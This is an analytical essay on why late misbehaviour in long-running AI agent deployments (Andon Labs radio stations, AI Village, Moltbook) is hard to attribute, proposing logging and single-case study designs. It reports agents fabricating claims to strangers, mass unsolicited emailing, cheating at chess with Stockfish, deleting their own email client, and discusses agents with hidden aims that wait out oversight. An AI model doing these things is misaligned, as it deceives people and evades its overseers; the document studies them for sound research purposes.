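Readers can easily attribute behaviour to the wrong model. The post opens by listing the current models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3), but most of the behaviour it describes came from their predecessors. None of the current models had been on air for more than two weeks when the post appeared on 13 May. The Decoder credits the pleasant first week to Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the company's table lists Gemini 3 Pro as on air at the time. A reader of that article would conclude that the newest model began well and then deteriorated.

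### A new tool at the GPT station

The GPT station's broadcasts became shorter on the day the agent gained web search. This same-day match is much better evidence than Gemini's 20-day lag. It suggests that the operators' change contributed to the shorter broadcasts and that the agent did not slowly drift towards brevity.

The match does not show how the change worked. Search results take up room in the prompt and may have crowded out the agent's earlier, longer scripts. An agent that spends some of its turns reading news may also have less time to write. The update that added web search may also have changed the prompt or scaffold in other ways, which a log entry reading "added search" would not show.

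A change in length can distort other measurements. Andon Labs scored the stations on vocabulary diversity, which it calculated as the number of different words divided by the total. According to The Decoder, GPT scored 35%, well above the others. This ratio tends to rise as a text gets shorter, because a long text repeats common words such as "the" more often. Unless the company compared samples of equal length, a station's vocabulary could appear to become more diverse just because the station talked less. Similarly, if an agent's messages become half as long, the number of false statements per message may fall without the agent becoming more honest.

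### The Claude station kept one model

The Claude station is a useful contrast because it ran on Haiku 4.5 from 9 December to 30 April. On 8 January, 30 days in, the agent began talking about the killing of a woman by an immigration agent in Minneapolis. It named the victim, condemned the White House and spent the rest of its budget on protest songs. In one broadcast it described tear gas and clashes with federal agents, then played Katy Perry's "Roar".

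No model swap occurred that could explain the Claude agent's activism. The news event had only just happened, so it is an obvious candidate for explaining at least the timing. An automatic message that the operators had set up to keep the station going may also have influenced the agent. The timeline also needs the date when this agent could first search the web, since the GPT station gained that ability partway through. If the Claude agent gained it in early January, its activism might reflect its first real contact with the news rather than a change in its outlook.

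The other stations provide a rough comparison. The Decoder reports that GPT mentioned real political figures or bodies 1.3 times a day on average and never more than 11 times in a day, while each of the other three passed 100 on several days. If all four agents could read the same news in January, the news alone was not enough to produce an activist, and something about the Claude agent, either its model or its first 30 days on air, must have contributed. If GPT could not yet search, we can infer much less from its silence in January.

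According to The Decoder, Andon Labs thinks the choice of story was "probably arbitrary" and that a different news cycle would likely have radicalised the agent around another cause. It is easy to believe that chance decided which story the agent fixed on, but a single run cannot establish that it would have fixed on another one if the news had been different. If the company is right, 8 January is when the agent settled on a subject, and we have to look earlier for the underlying reason for its behaviour.

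All of this could have happened without the agent waiting for the right moment to act. Political activism also isn't clearly misbehaviour in a disc jockey that has been told to develop a personality. Even if we counted it as misbehaviour, the unchanged model would leave open the possibility that the agent had been holding back since December, while the news event would explain the date without assuming this. Showing that the model wasn't swapped rules out one innocent explanation for late misbehaviour, but several others remain.

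After Opus 4.7 took over on 30 April, the station apparently became more stable. If the new model stayed calm despite having months of protest and complaint in its prompt, that would be some evidence in its favour. But the scaffold changed at around the same time.

### Several changes in one spring

Three stations changed model on 30 April and the fourth on 2 May. At some point before the post appeared, Andon Labs also moved all four to the scaffold it uses for its shop, café and vending machines. The old scaffold ran a simple loop in which the agent picked a song, queued it, wrote commentary, checked X and started again. The new one also lets agents spend time in a "back office", send emails and manage longer tasks. Without a date for the move, nobody outside the company can tell whether a change seen in early May followed the new model, the new scaffold or both. If the company made the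 two changes together, knowing the date would still not be enough to separate their effects.

After the switch to Grok 4.3, only about 3% of Grok's 5,404 generated messages contained spoken text. The Decoder presents this as a drastic effect of the new model, but the new scaffold might produce roughly the same share with any model, because an agent with a back office has many reasons to write messages that listeners never hear. Comparing Grok's share with those of the other three stations under the same scaffold would test this.

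Later in May, the Grok station got stuck and introduced the same Miles Davis track repeatedly for hours. In the Hacker News discussion *We let AIs run radio stations*, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson attributed this to Grok 4.3 "not doing so well". Another participant suspected that the conversation had outgrown the model's context window and the system prompt had dropped out. Both explanations fit what listeners heard. If the second is correct, the fault was in how the scaffold trimmed the conversation, and a different model might have got stuck too.

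The stations' income has the same problem. Andon Labs partly blamed the old scaffold for weak business results, which by mid-May included just one sponsorship deal, worth $45. By 7 July the stations had earned about $5,700 between them, according to Shimabukuro. A larger audience probably explains the increase better than the new scaffold does. The stations had almost no listeners until the public launch on 14 May, after which thousands of people tuned in. The agents reportedly made little use of their new business tools and mostly carried on buying songs and talking.

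### The 84 days that do not fit

Building a timeline also lets readers check a report's claims against each other. Andon Labs says the Grok agent reported the same weather, 56 degrees with clear skies, about every three minutes for 84 days straight. The start date given for this is 11 March, but the post is dated 13 May, only 63 days later. Grok 4.3 arrived on 2 May, only 52 days after the start date. For the count to be right, the repetition must have begun by 19 February.

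The account of the Gemini station also gives 84 days for the fixed template, and there the figure fits the dates. Counting back 84 days from Gemini 3 Flash's last day, 28 April, gives 4 February, which agrees with the statement that the template was in place by February. Someone may have copied the figure from one station to the other, or the Grok agent may have begun its weather reports before 11 March. Until the company clears this up, we can safely say only that the Grok agent repeated itself for a long time.

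The Decoder repeats the 84-day figure for Grok without comment, although anyone could have caught the error with a calendar. Its report relies on the first one, so it cannot confirm the figure.

### Changes behind the provider's interface

The operators made the changes described so far and could have logged them. But most long runs use a model that another company serves over the internet, and that company can change what the agent receives under the same model name without the operators noticing.

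Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. From 5 August, some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. On 25 August, a faulty setting began to make some models produce very unlikely tokens, such as Thai characters in an English reply. An update on the same day exposed a compiler bug that could discard the most probable next token. Anthropic confirmed this bug affected Haiku 3.5 and suspected it affected two other models.

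Even the smallest of these rates matters in a long run. If each call had independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, an agent that made 500 calls would have had a 98% chance of at least one bad response. But the routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Fewer agents would therefore have been affected, but each would have received many bad responses in a row. Two replicates with identical settings could have been treated differently, and their operators would have attributed the difference to chance.

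If an agent has memory, the effects of a fault can also outlast the fault. Anthropic notes that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, which is one reason the company's own evaluations missed the problem. But if the agent saves a bad conclusion to its notes on 31 August, the mistake can still be in its prompt in October, long after engineers have fixed the servers. Someone who looked only for behaviour that began and ended with the fault would miss such lasting effects.

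A more recent case is closer to what worries researchers who do long runs. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 to its coding agent and to the Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the coding agent's default reasoning effort from high to medium, then reversed this on 7 April. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning. The software was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session idle for more than an hour, but it cleared it again on every later turn. The agent therefore kept working while losing its record of why it had chosen to do what it was doing. From 16 to 20 April, an instruction to write less made the agent's code worse.

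Users described the second fault as forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool, which an observer could easily mistake for drift in an agent's third month. An agent that stopped work every evening, as those in AI Village do, would have crossed the one-hour threshold every night if it ran on the affected software. The API was unaffected, so two teams using the same model could have seen quite different behavior.

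A researcher can check provider records such as Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a dated incident log on the company's status page. For the Claude radio station, such records rule out the known faults. The 2025 faults ended before the station went on air, and the 2026 changes affected Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 but not Haiku 4.5. The station began using Opus 4.7 ten days after the last of these problems ended. However, these records appear late. The first 2025 fault began on 5 August, and the full account was published on 17 September.

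Operators can detect changes sooner from their own logs. InfoQ (2026) describes how Stella Laurenzo, working outside Anthropic, analysed 6,852 session files from the coding agent, containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had moved from researching before it acted towards editing straight away. The company's account did not verify all her claims, but the symptoms it described broadly matched hers. Her analysis was possible because she had the full sessions, including tool calls and reasoning as well as final outputs.

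Researchers can also send the model the same test questions every day, outside the run. If the answers change on the same day as the agent's behaviour, a change by the provider may be the cause. This check would quickly catch stray Thai characters but could easily miss subtler faults. With the instruction to write less, Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation only after weeks of internal testing had shown nothing. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 77% correct, at the usual significance threshold, requires about 2,900 questions before the change and as many after it, so stable answers are only weak evidence that nothing changed.

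### Designs for a single case

Psychologists and doctors often have to judge a treatment from one patient, and they have developed study designs for this. They generally control when the change happens and measure the behaviour many times before and after it. Four of these designs would have helped at Andon FM.

**A stable baseline.** The researcher measures the behaviour repeatedly and makes the change only once the measurements have settled down, or at least follow a predictable trend. An interrupted time series puts this into an equation. For the length of the GPT station's broadcasts on day *t*, with web search arriving on day *T*, it would be

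*L*ₜ = *a* + *bt* + *cS*ₜ + *d*(*t* − *T*)*S*ₜ + *e*ₜ,

where *S*ₜ is 0 before search arrives and 1 afterwards. The number *b* is the trend that was already under way, *c* is the sudden jump when search arrives, *d* is any change in the trend after that, and *e*ₜ is the day's random variation. A large negative *c* with *b* near zero would mean that broadcasts had been steady and then abruptly shortened. A negative *b* would mean that they had been getting shorter anyway.

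Days in one run are not independent, because the agent reads text from the day before. If each day's random variation has a correlation *r* with the previous day's, *n* days carry about as much information about the average as *n*(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*) independent days. At a correlation of 0.8, a month of measurements carries little more information than three independent days. The Gemini station had only one week before its model swap, and the agent's style was already changing, so no statistical correction could have made that comparison reliable. Andon Labs would have had to leave Gemini 3 Pro on air for longer.

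When a run has several agents, the operators can stagger a change so that it reaches each agent at a different time. A news event affects all the agents at once, whereas the effect of a new model should appear at each station after its own swap. Suppose Andon Labs had made the four spring swaps in random order, three weeks apart. There are 24 possible orders, so if the swaps had no effect, the chance that the stations changed in the same order as the swaps would be 1/24, or about 4%. Andon Labs instead swapped three stations on one day and the fourth two days later, which lost nearly all of this information. Moving the stations to the new scaffold on dates well away from the swaps would also have shown whether Grok's silence and Claude's calm came from the models.

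A researcher can switch a change back to see whether the behaviour returns to what it was. Web search at the GPT station would have been ideal for this because the operators could turn it off and on. Suppose they had run four weeks with search and four without, in random order. There are 70 possible orders. If search had no effect, the probability that every week without it would have longer broadcasts than every week with it would be 1/70. This calculation holds even if each week resembles the one before, because it relies only on the random order.

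After a model swap, switching back is a less clean test because the agent's memory carries over. If Andon Labs had brought back Gemini 3 Pro in mid-January, its memory would already have contained hundreds of copies of "Stay in the manifest". The test would still have been useful, because if the catchphrase had survived, the text was enough to sustain it even in a model that had not started it, and if it had died out, Gemini 3 Flash was probably needed to keep it going. Switching back could have settled very little at the Claude station, where there had been no swap to reverse and the agent could not unlearn the news.

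To compare the old and new models side by side, the operators save the agent's complete state before a swap, including its notes, schedule and recent history. They then run copies from that state on each model over the same days, ideally several per model so that chance differences between copies become visible. News and the passage of time affect both groups equally, so the model is the main systematic difference between them.

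At the Gemini station, running copies of the saved state of 28 April with each model would have shown whether Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped using the template sooner than Gemini 3 Flash. Also starting each model fresh would have covered all four combinations of model and starting state, and shown whether either model develops a template on its own. Private copies are usually unrealistic when an agent deals with the public, but the stations had hardly any listeners before 14 May, so a copy would have run under nearly the same conditions as the original.

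The stuck Grok station would have been even easier to test. Under Petersson's explanation, another model given the same saved prompt would carry on normally, while under the rival explanation, Grok 4.3 would recover once the system prompt was restored. Running copies for a few hours could have distinguished between the two. For the Claude station, the operators could have started copies from 7 January and given half of them different headlines. If those agents had taken up another cause just as fervently, that would have been some evidence for Andon Labs' view that the story was arbitrary.

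## Accounting for operators and other people

People also change a run while it is going on, and their influence is easy to miss because it often reaches the agent as ordinary text in its prompt. Operators plan some inputs, such as a new goal, but they also rescue stuck agents and correct ones that have misbehaved. Outsiders advise, distract and provoke the agents. Each kind of intervention biases claims about misbehaviour late in a run in a different way.

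AI Village has had all four. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, counts 16 goals and 19 models between April and December 2025, with a new goal every one to four weeks. AI Village's FAQ describes intervention as very rare, but also mentions one to four steering messages in a typical week of 20 running hours, on top of the message that opens each goal. At that rate, almost any new behaviour will start within a few days of a staff message, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the message caused it.

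### New goals bring new opportunities

In December 2025, the AI Village team set its agents a chess tournament and found that the only checkmates came from agents that used Stockfish, a chess program, instead of choosing their own moves. On a timeline, this is the first cheating at chess in nine months, but the agents had no chance to cheat at chess until the staff scheduled the tournament.

Unsolicited email is a harder case, because the agents had Gmail accounts from the beginning and their first goal, raising money for charity in April 2025, gave them a reason to write to strangers. They sent little of it early on partly because they struggled to use email. According to AI Digest, the site that hosts the village, several agents could not work out that the "To" field needs an email address, and o1 never managed to send the message it had drafted to a teammate.

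By October, newer models could use Gmail, and the staff had asked them to reduce global poverty, which led them to write to charities. In December, the staff asked them to perform as many acts of kindness as possible, for many different people, and to get confirmation that each recipient appreciated it. The number of unsolicited emails per month would rise steeply over the year even if no agent's inclinations had changed.

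It is better to count false claims per email and to compare emails sent under the same goal. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* does this informally for a campaign to promote a puzzle game. Most of the Claude agents started out accurate and began inventing things after about five to ten emails, though Sonnet 4.5 did so from its first email. Because the goal stayed the same, this is better evidence of drift than any monthly total.

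### Rescues and removals

In the summer of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept misclicking, concluded that its computer was broken and spent two weeks convinced that it was trapped. Carrigan (2026), in *Why we need a machine sociology #5*, quotes the plea for human intervention that Gemini published on 9 July. AI Village's staff fixed its computer and talked to it. *Saving Gemini*, also from AI Village, reports that when Gemini later wrote a manifesto about a "hostile, intelligent adversary operating through the system", the staff asked the other agents to help over chat and let them take over its computer on request.

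When staff rescue an agent, researchers can't see where its drift would have led. An agent that believes an adversary controls its computer might go on to sabotage something, or it might withdraw for a month. A rescue can also add misbehaviour to the record, because an agent that would have stayed stuck and committed few offences may instead be active for months. The agent may even learn from being rescued. If Gemini's notes recorded that a dramatic plea had brought help, that might have influenced the later manifesto, so a researcher should read the notes before treating the two episodes as independent.

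Removing an agent has a more predictable effect. The team retired o3 after it spent months spreading false information, including a 93-person contact list that did not exist. Any village-wide count of false statements should fall after that, even if the remaining agents don't change. Tekofsky reports that the agents of late 2025 tended to be more truthful than those of early 2025. Most of the improvement may well come from newer models, but she would need separate counts for each agent to show this.

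### A rule that came two months late

Over two weeks in autumn 2025, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most contained fabricated claims, such as that Heifer International was using the agents' tool. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. Many of the emails were for a goal of reducing global poverty, which ran from 20 to 31 October according to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025). The team wrote about the emails in November but did not yet forbid them.

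The kindness goal began on 22 December. By Christmas Day the agents had counted 157 acts, many of them thank-you emails to well-known programmers. One went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, who responded with public fury. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) uses the village's data to reconstruct how Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address in the records of a code repository. It also includes a reply from Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, who conceded that the team should probably have changed the prompt during the poverty goal. The team acted this time because people had reacted more negatively than it expected.

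According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), a log summarised by a Claude model, Binksmith told the agents at 18:00 on 26 December not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. By 18:37, when he also banned them from commenting or proposing code changes on GitHub, the agents had begun preparing open-source contributions to replace the emails.

By the following April, agents had to request approval before contacting strangers, and the staff approved only messages that would substantially benefit the recipient. The rule did not cover AIs outside the village. During that month's fundraiser, the agents aimed most of their promotion at other AIs, and one Opus agent wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on a small blogging platform for agents. This commenting may not count as misbehaviour, but it closely resembles the mass emailing.

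A reader who saw only the agent platforms might say this flood took a year to emerge. But the rule does not explain every change of channel. Gemini 3 Pro planned to fix bugs on GitHub on the first day of the kindness goal, four days before the email ban. The agents had also spent the week before the fundraiser interacting with outside agents. To show that a rule displaced a behaviour, a researcher needs counts for each channel before and after the rule.

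### How a correction censors the record

The agents sent no unsolicited email after 26 December, but we can infer little from this about what they would have done without the staff's ban, because several explanations fit. They might have resumed the next day if the staff had lifted the ban, or the notes they wrote about consent might have changed how they treated people in general. An agent with hidden aims would also have sent no email, since it would have learned which acts people notice and had another reason to wait.

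Statisticians call a run censored if it ends, or someone alters it, before they can observe the event of interest. Censoring is particularly hard to account for when operators cause it by correcting an offence, because they correct the runs that already look worst.

Suppose we run 100 replicates of the shop agent from the earlier example. In 40 of them, the agent starts telling suppliers small lies in week 10 and will commit a serious fraud in week 20 unless someone intervenes. In the other 60, it stays honest. The operators correct every small lie in week 11, and no frauds follow. The observed fraud rate is 0 in 100 if the corrected runs are counted as clean and 0 in 60 if they are left out, but it would have been 40% without the corrections.

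The usual methods of survival analysis don't solve this problem, because they assume that runs that leave the study early were no more likely to end in fraud than similar runs that stayed. Here the operators selected runs for correction because the agent had begun to lie. Without further assumptions, we can conclude only that the rate of fraud without correction lies between 0%, if none of the 40 corrected runs would have ended in fraud, and 40%, if all of them would have. For a single corrected run, the same reasoning gives a range of 0% to 100%.

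Staff sometimes correct agents before they commit even a first offence. When the agents recruited people for an experiment, staff stepped in to keep them from unintentionally misleading participants about payment and ethics board approval. A list of offences would omit this episode, although it is evidence of what the agents were about to do.

An approval tool loses less information than a ban. The agent still writes the message, so a researcher who keeps the refused requests can count what it tried to send. That count probably understates how often it would send such messages unsupervised, because the agent knows that a person will read each request.

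### The charity goal a year later

On 2 April 2026, the AI Village team gave its agents the original fundraising goal again. Tekofsky reports in *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) that they raised $510, about a quarter of the first total, although she considers the newer agents far more capable. The table draws on that article, her *Season 1 Recap*, and the two goal logs. The later log is AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026).

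| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Main models | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, o1 | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Changes of model | Three replacements | Two additions near the end |
| Group chat | Open to the public | Agents only |
| Writing to strangers | Allowed | Only with approval |
| Charity | Helen Keller International, Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |
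| Agents' earlier history | None | Earlier goals, including a week among outside agents |
| Total to beat | None | $232, corrected to about $2,000 on Day 378 |

Viewers had been the main donors in 2025, and Tekofsky thinks the total fell mainly because fewer people were excited to follow along. Viewers could no longer talk to the agents, and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. This is plausible, but several other differences could also have lowered the total. Until Day 378, more than halfway through, the agents thought they had to beat only $232, and they had already raised $300. On the same day, a bug in the new approval tool lost all their requests to contact people. *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, a post by Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) on the programming site DEV, described the agents as still waiting for approvals and posting on agent platforms in the meantime.

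The second fundraiser is not a replicate of the first, because both the starting state and the conditions had changed. It does support the claim that agents can raise some money, even with less help from the public. It can't show whether newer models are better or worse at fundraising, or how much the total would vary by chance. Tekofsky accepts this, calling the village a field experiment and noting that the first AI-run fundraiser can happen only once.

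The same limits apply to conclusions about the agents' honesty. If the 2026 agents had sent no invented testimonials to strangers, the approval process could explain that just as well as improvements in the models. Running two groups of agents in the same month, with open chat for only one, would be a fairer test of Tekofsky's explanation, though the groups might compete for the same donors.

### Outsiders in the chat and the inbox

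While the chat was open, viewers persuaded agents to play Wordle, plan trips to Warsaw and attempt an OnlyFans page. They also prevented mistakes. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to thank donors at an email address it had made up, a viewer had to point out that the address did not exist. So outsiders can make agents look worse or better than they would alone.

The project's accounts give different dates for the end of this influence. The FAQ says that viewers could post from April to August 2025, while Tekofsky's review says that the team closed the chat midway through a goal that had begun by June and that no humans were in the chat from July. Gemini's plea of 9 July falls in the disputed period, so it is necessary to check the chat transcript before claiming that Gemini despaired without encouragement.

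Outsiders can still reach the agents by email and on other websites, which mattered a great deal in a case from August 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had borrowed play money on Manifold, a prediction market, and announced just after midday on 7 August that it would not repay the loan. From the dates alone, this could look like deferred misbehaviour, in which the agent promised to repay the loan and defaulted when it came due.

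The project's recordings suggest otherwise. In *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, a viewer, floomf2653, used them to trace the decision. Late on the morning of 6 August, the agent still treated the debt in its reasoning as one it had to pay, and it was considering selling an investment at a loss to do so. Two hours later, someone hacked its account and sent most of its balance away. Other users then pressed it to repay. GLM-5.2, an agent whose task was to look after the other agents' wellbeing, described their messages as a coordinated pressure campaign. At 3:57 pm, Opus 4.6 changed a line in its memory from ignoring all spam to ignoring "ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign".

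The viewer concludes that the hack, GLM-5.2's warning and the new line in memory led to the refusal. This is one person's reading, and an agent's recorded reasoning may not include everything that influenced its choices. Still, the recorded intention to repay makes a plan to default less likely, and the hack is a confound that might not appear in the agent's messages.

### Can timing reveal who is behind a post?

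The problem is worse on Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Within days, its agents appeared to be claiming consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. But the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and the site's exposed database let people post as any agent.

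Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tries to separate human-directed accounts from autonomous ones by the timing of their posts. Most agents ran on OpenClaw, a scaffold that wakes the agent on a schedule, which for Moltbook meant every four hours or more. A person, by contrast, can prompt an agent at any moment. Li therefore calculates the coefficient of variation of the gaps between an account's posts,

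CoV = (standard deviation of the gaps) / (mean gap).

An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, and one that posts at random times scores about 1. Li labels accounts below 0.5 autonomous and those above 1.0 human-influenced. The data cover 226,938 posts and 55,932 accounts over 14 days. Of the accounts the method could classify, 15.3% came out as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% in between. None of six viral themes started with a clearly autonomous account, and Li attributes four of them to humans.

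These percentages describe only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts. The other 82% posted too little to classify, so the accounts labelled autonomous make up less than 3% of the total. Li also acknowledges having no posts known to be human-directed or autonomous to test the labels against. Signals from the posts' content and from the accounts' owners showed no significant association with timing. The main evidence that the method works is therefore a security shutdown.

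Li's account of the shutdown is inconsistent. Li gives its length as 44 hours, but the times in the methods section, from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, are about 68 hours apart. The introduction also dates the start to 1 February, which would fit 44 hours. On either date the site was down on 2 February, yet the paper counts 101 comments by four accounts that day. Li reports that human-influenced accounts returned first and treats this as validation. Elsewhere in the paper, the scheduled agents resume before the humans, and Li treats that as support for the method too. The site had reset every agent's login, so people had to reconnect them all, and neither order would be strong evidence of autonomy.

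The shutdown may also have distorted the scores. Li removed gaps shorter than a second but mentions no adjustment for the outage. Take an agent that posts exactly every four hours, with *k* such gaps and one gap of 44 hours. Its score is

CoV = 10√*k* / (*k* + 11).

With 20 regular gaps this is 1.44, which Li's method would label human-influenced. Even an agent that kept to its schedule for the whole 14 days would score just above 1. Unless Li corrected for this without saying so, the method misclassified many perfectly regular agents that were active both before and after the outage.

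This could also explain the validation result. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. These accounts were probably more likely to have been active before the shutdown, so their records would contain the long gap, unlike those of accounts that joined later.

Other studies of Moltbook cast doubt on treating irregular timing as a sign of human control. *Autoreflection* (2026) notes that an agent may wake off schedule because somebody mentioned it, a failed request was retried or its owner's laptop was shut. *Form Without Function* (2026) found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active persistent agents, many of which acted more than once a minute, far too fast for a person. That study counted comments as well as posts, so its scores are not directly comparable with Li's. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026)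 looked instead for signs such as a nightly break long enough for sleep, and flagged only 8.8% of its sample as possibly human-controlled.

Regular timing can at best suggest what triggered a post, not who chose its subject. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and topics. An owner could tell an agent to denounce humanity every four hours, and Li's method would classify it as autonomous. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) goes further, arguing that no method can attribute individual Moltbook posts to an autonomous or a human-directed origin.

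Li is probably right that people staged some of the famous posts, but the timing data don't show how many. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks and warns that errors may remain. Anyone who wants to cite a Moltbook post as spontaneous misbehaviour needs the owner's instructions and the agent's full prompt, and the public posts include neither.

### Deliberate provocation and realism

Some studies provoke agents on purpose. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of OpenClaw agents. One agent disabled its own email client to protect a secret, but only after a researcher had pressed it to delete the evidence and twice approved the drastic option. Shapira and colleagues wanted to find vulnerabilities rather than estimate how often they occur, and they report that humans initiated most of the agents' actions. The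 failures are real but not spontaneous, so their dates mostly reflect when somebody tried a particular attack.

Shapira and colleagues defend the approach by arguing that publicly deployed agents will meet people like this. The same defence applies to operators. A company that lets an agent run its shop will also set goals, restart the agent when it gets stuck and forbid behaviour that draws complaints. A run without such people would be less realistic, and its results might not apply to any agent in use.

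This is a good reason to keep operators in a run, provided the conclusion is about agents under that kind of supervision, not what the model would do if left alone. The supervision must also resemble what a real deployment would have. The AI Village staff sometimes let agents stray from a goal to see what happens, which few shop owners would do. Drug trials face a similar choice when patients take extra medicine. Researchers can estimate the effect of a treatment along with whatever else patients take, or the effect it would have had alone, but they have to decide which they want and record the extra medicine either way.

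### What an intervention log must contain

Interventions belong on the same timeline as changes of model or scaffold, but they need exact times as well as dates. A log with only dates would not show that the two bans in December were 37 minutes apart.

The reason for an intervention shows what kind of censoring took place. Pausing a run to repair a server usually has little to do with how the agents are behaving, whereas a ban prompted by their emails does. If operators intervened because of a public complaint, the date of the intervention depends partly on who happened to receive an email. Operators should record the reason at the time, before they know how the agents will respond.

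The log should reproduce the exact text, because a paraphrase can hide a hint. "Told the agents to stop emailing" could describe a one-line ban or a lecture on consent that the agents might later repeat as if it were their own idea. AI Village's messages are visible in its group chat, which is better than most projects do. But Binksmith also changed the agents' prompt on 26 December, and a reader would need the wording before and after that change. The log should also include requests for approval that were refused.

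Finally, the entry should state whether the operators set their rule for intervening before the run began. An automatic message, like the one Andon Labs used at its radio stations, follows such a rule, so another team could apply it in every replicate. AI Village's staff, by contrast, sometimes step in when agents diverge greatly from a goal but often choose not to, so nobody could reproduce their decisions from the FAQ. A usable rule would name the trigger and the response. For example, operators might send a particular message within an hour of the first false claim in an email to a stranger. They should also log any departure from the rule, including decisions not to act when they see the trigger.

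## Separating the model's tendencies from one run's history

Even if the operators of a long run log everything, never intervene and never change the model, the run shows only one of the many histories the agent could have had. Continuing it for another hundred days would add detail about that history but reveal little about how the others would have gone.

### An urn that settles by chance

The Pólya urn, a standard example in probability, starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this. Each draw makes the drawn colour more likely next time, much as an agent that reads its own notes may become more likely to repeat its earlier actions.

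Consider any sequence of *n* draws, *k* of them red. At each draw, the chance of the colour that came up is the number of balls of that colour divided by the total number of balls. The totals run 2, 3, 4 and so on up to *n* + 1. The red counts run from 1 to *k* and the black counts from 1 to *n* − *k*. Multiplying these chances gives *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, whatever the order of the colours. There are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such orders, so the probability of exactly *k* red draws is

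1/(*n* + 1).

After 100 draws, every number of red draws from 0 to 100 is equally likely. As the draws continue, the share of red balls in each urn settles at its own value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

The first few draws affect the red share most. The first moves it from 1/2 to either 1/3 or 2/3, while the hundredth cannot move it by more than about one percentage point. If an urn has 82 red balls out of 102 after its hundredth draw, the chance is about 95% that its red share will settle between 72% and 87%. Someone who watched only this urn would see a strong and lasting tendency toward red, although the urn began with none. One urn in five ends up with at least 90% of its balls in a single colour.

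Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the average red share across all urns, which is 50%. An estimate from ten draws of one urn has a standard error of 32 percentage points. With 100 draws the error is 29 points, and even endless draws from that urn leave it at 29. Ten draws from each of ten urns reduce it to 10 points. The design-effect formula for agents who share a town gives the same answer. Two draws from one urn have a correlation of 1/3, so one urn can never provide more than three effective observations, the equivalent of one draw from each of three urns.

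A habit that lasts 100 days can likewise be a single observation. Suppose the shop agent falsely tells suppliers on 90 days out of 100 that a rival has offered a lower price. Its lying rate in this run is 90%, but perhaps it tried the lie on day 2, got a discount and saved the trick to its notes. In another run, the first supplier might have challenged the claim, and the agent might then have written a note to be honest.

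### Where agents differ from urns

Training gives a model tendencies, which are like extra balls in the urn at the start. With ten balls of each colour instead of one, the standard deviation of the final share falls from 29 percentage points to 11, so histories differ much less. With 18 red and two black, most urns end up close to 90% red. A researcher who finds a single urn at 90% red needs to look at other urns to tell whether it started with that mix or with one ball of each colour.

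The feedback may also be stronger or weaker than in Pólya's urn, where the chance of drawing a colour is exactly proportional to its share. If agents copy their past more strongly, each run locks into a single behaviour. If they copy it more weakly, all runs drift towards the same mixture, so one long run is a good guide to the others. How strongly they copy may depend on the scaffold and the behaviour.

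An urn also keeps every ball, whereas a scaffold trims or summarises old text. An agent that copied a random entry from its last hundred would eventually lose one colour by chance and could not recover it from its notes. A news story or a rescue by the staff could still bring that colour back, since outside events can add balls to the urn at any time. Agents can also invent new colours, such as the Gemini radio station's catchphrase.

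So the urn establishes only that a stable habit can arise without a strong underlying tendency. Finding out whether one did takes more runs.

### Would a fresh Gemini have blamed its computer?

Tekofsky, of the AI Village team, lists as a limitation of the project that it has only one persistent instance of each model, with one memory state. During a competition to run online shops, Gemini 2.5 Pro logged repeated interface errors in its memory and came to expect that its next misclick would be another system fault. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy would have developed the same pattern, but does not answer the question.

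A fresh copy of Gemini would probably have misclicked too, since Tekofsky considers computer use a weak point of the early 2025 models in general. It is less certain that a fresh copy would have blamed the computer, because once Gemini had done so in one note, it could build on that explanation in later ones. Gemini's complaints also led other agents to doubt their own computers, which may have seemed to confirm its belief.

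The tendency may extend beyond one run's history. In another project, the original Vending-Bench, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its money, and Gemini 2.0 Flash begged for something to do. But both models are older, and Backlund and Petersson picked these excerpts as illustrations, so this is weak evidence about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

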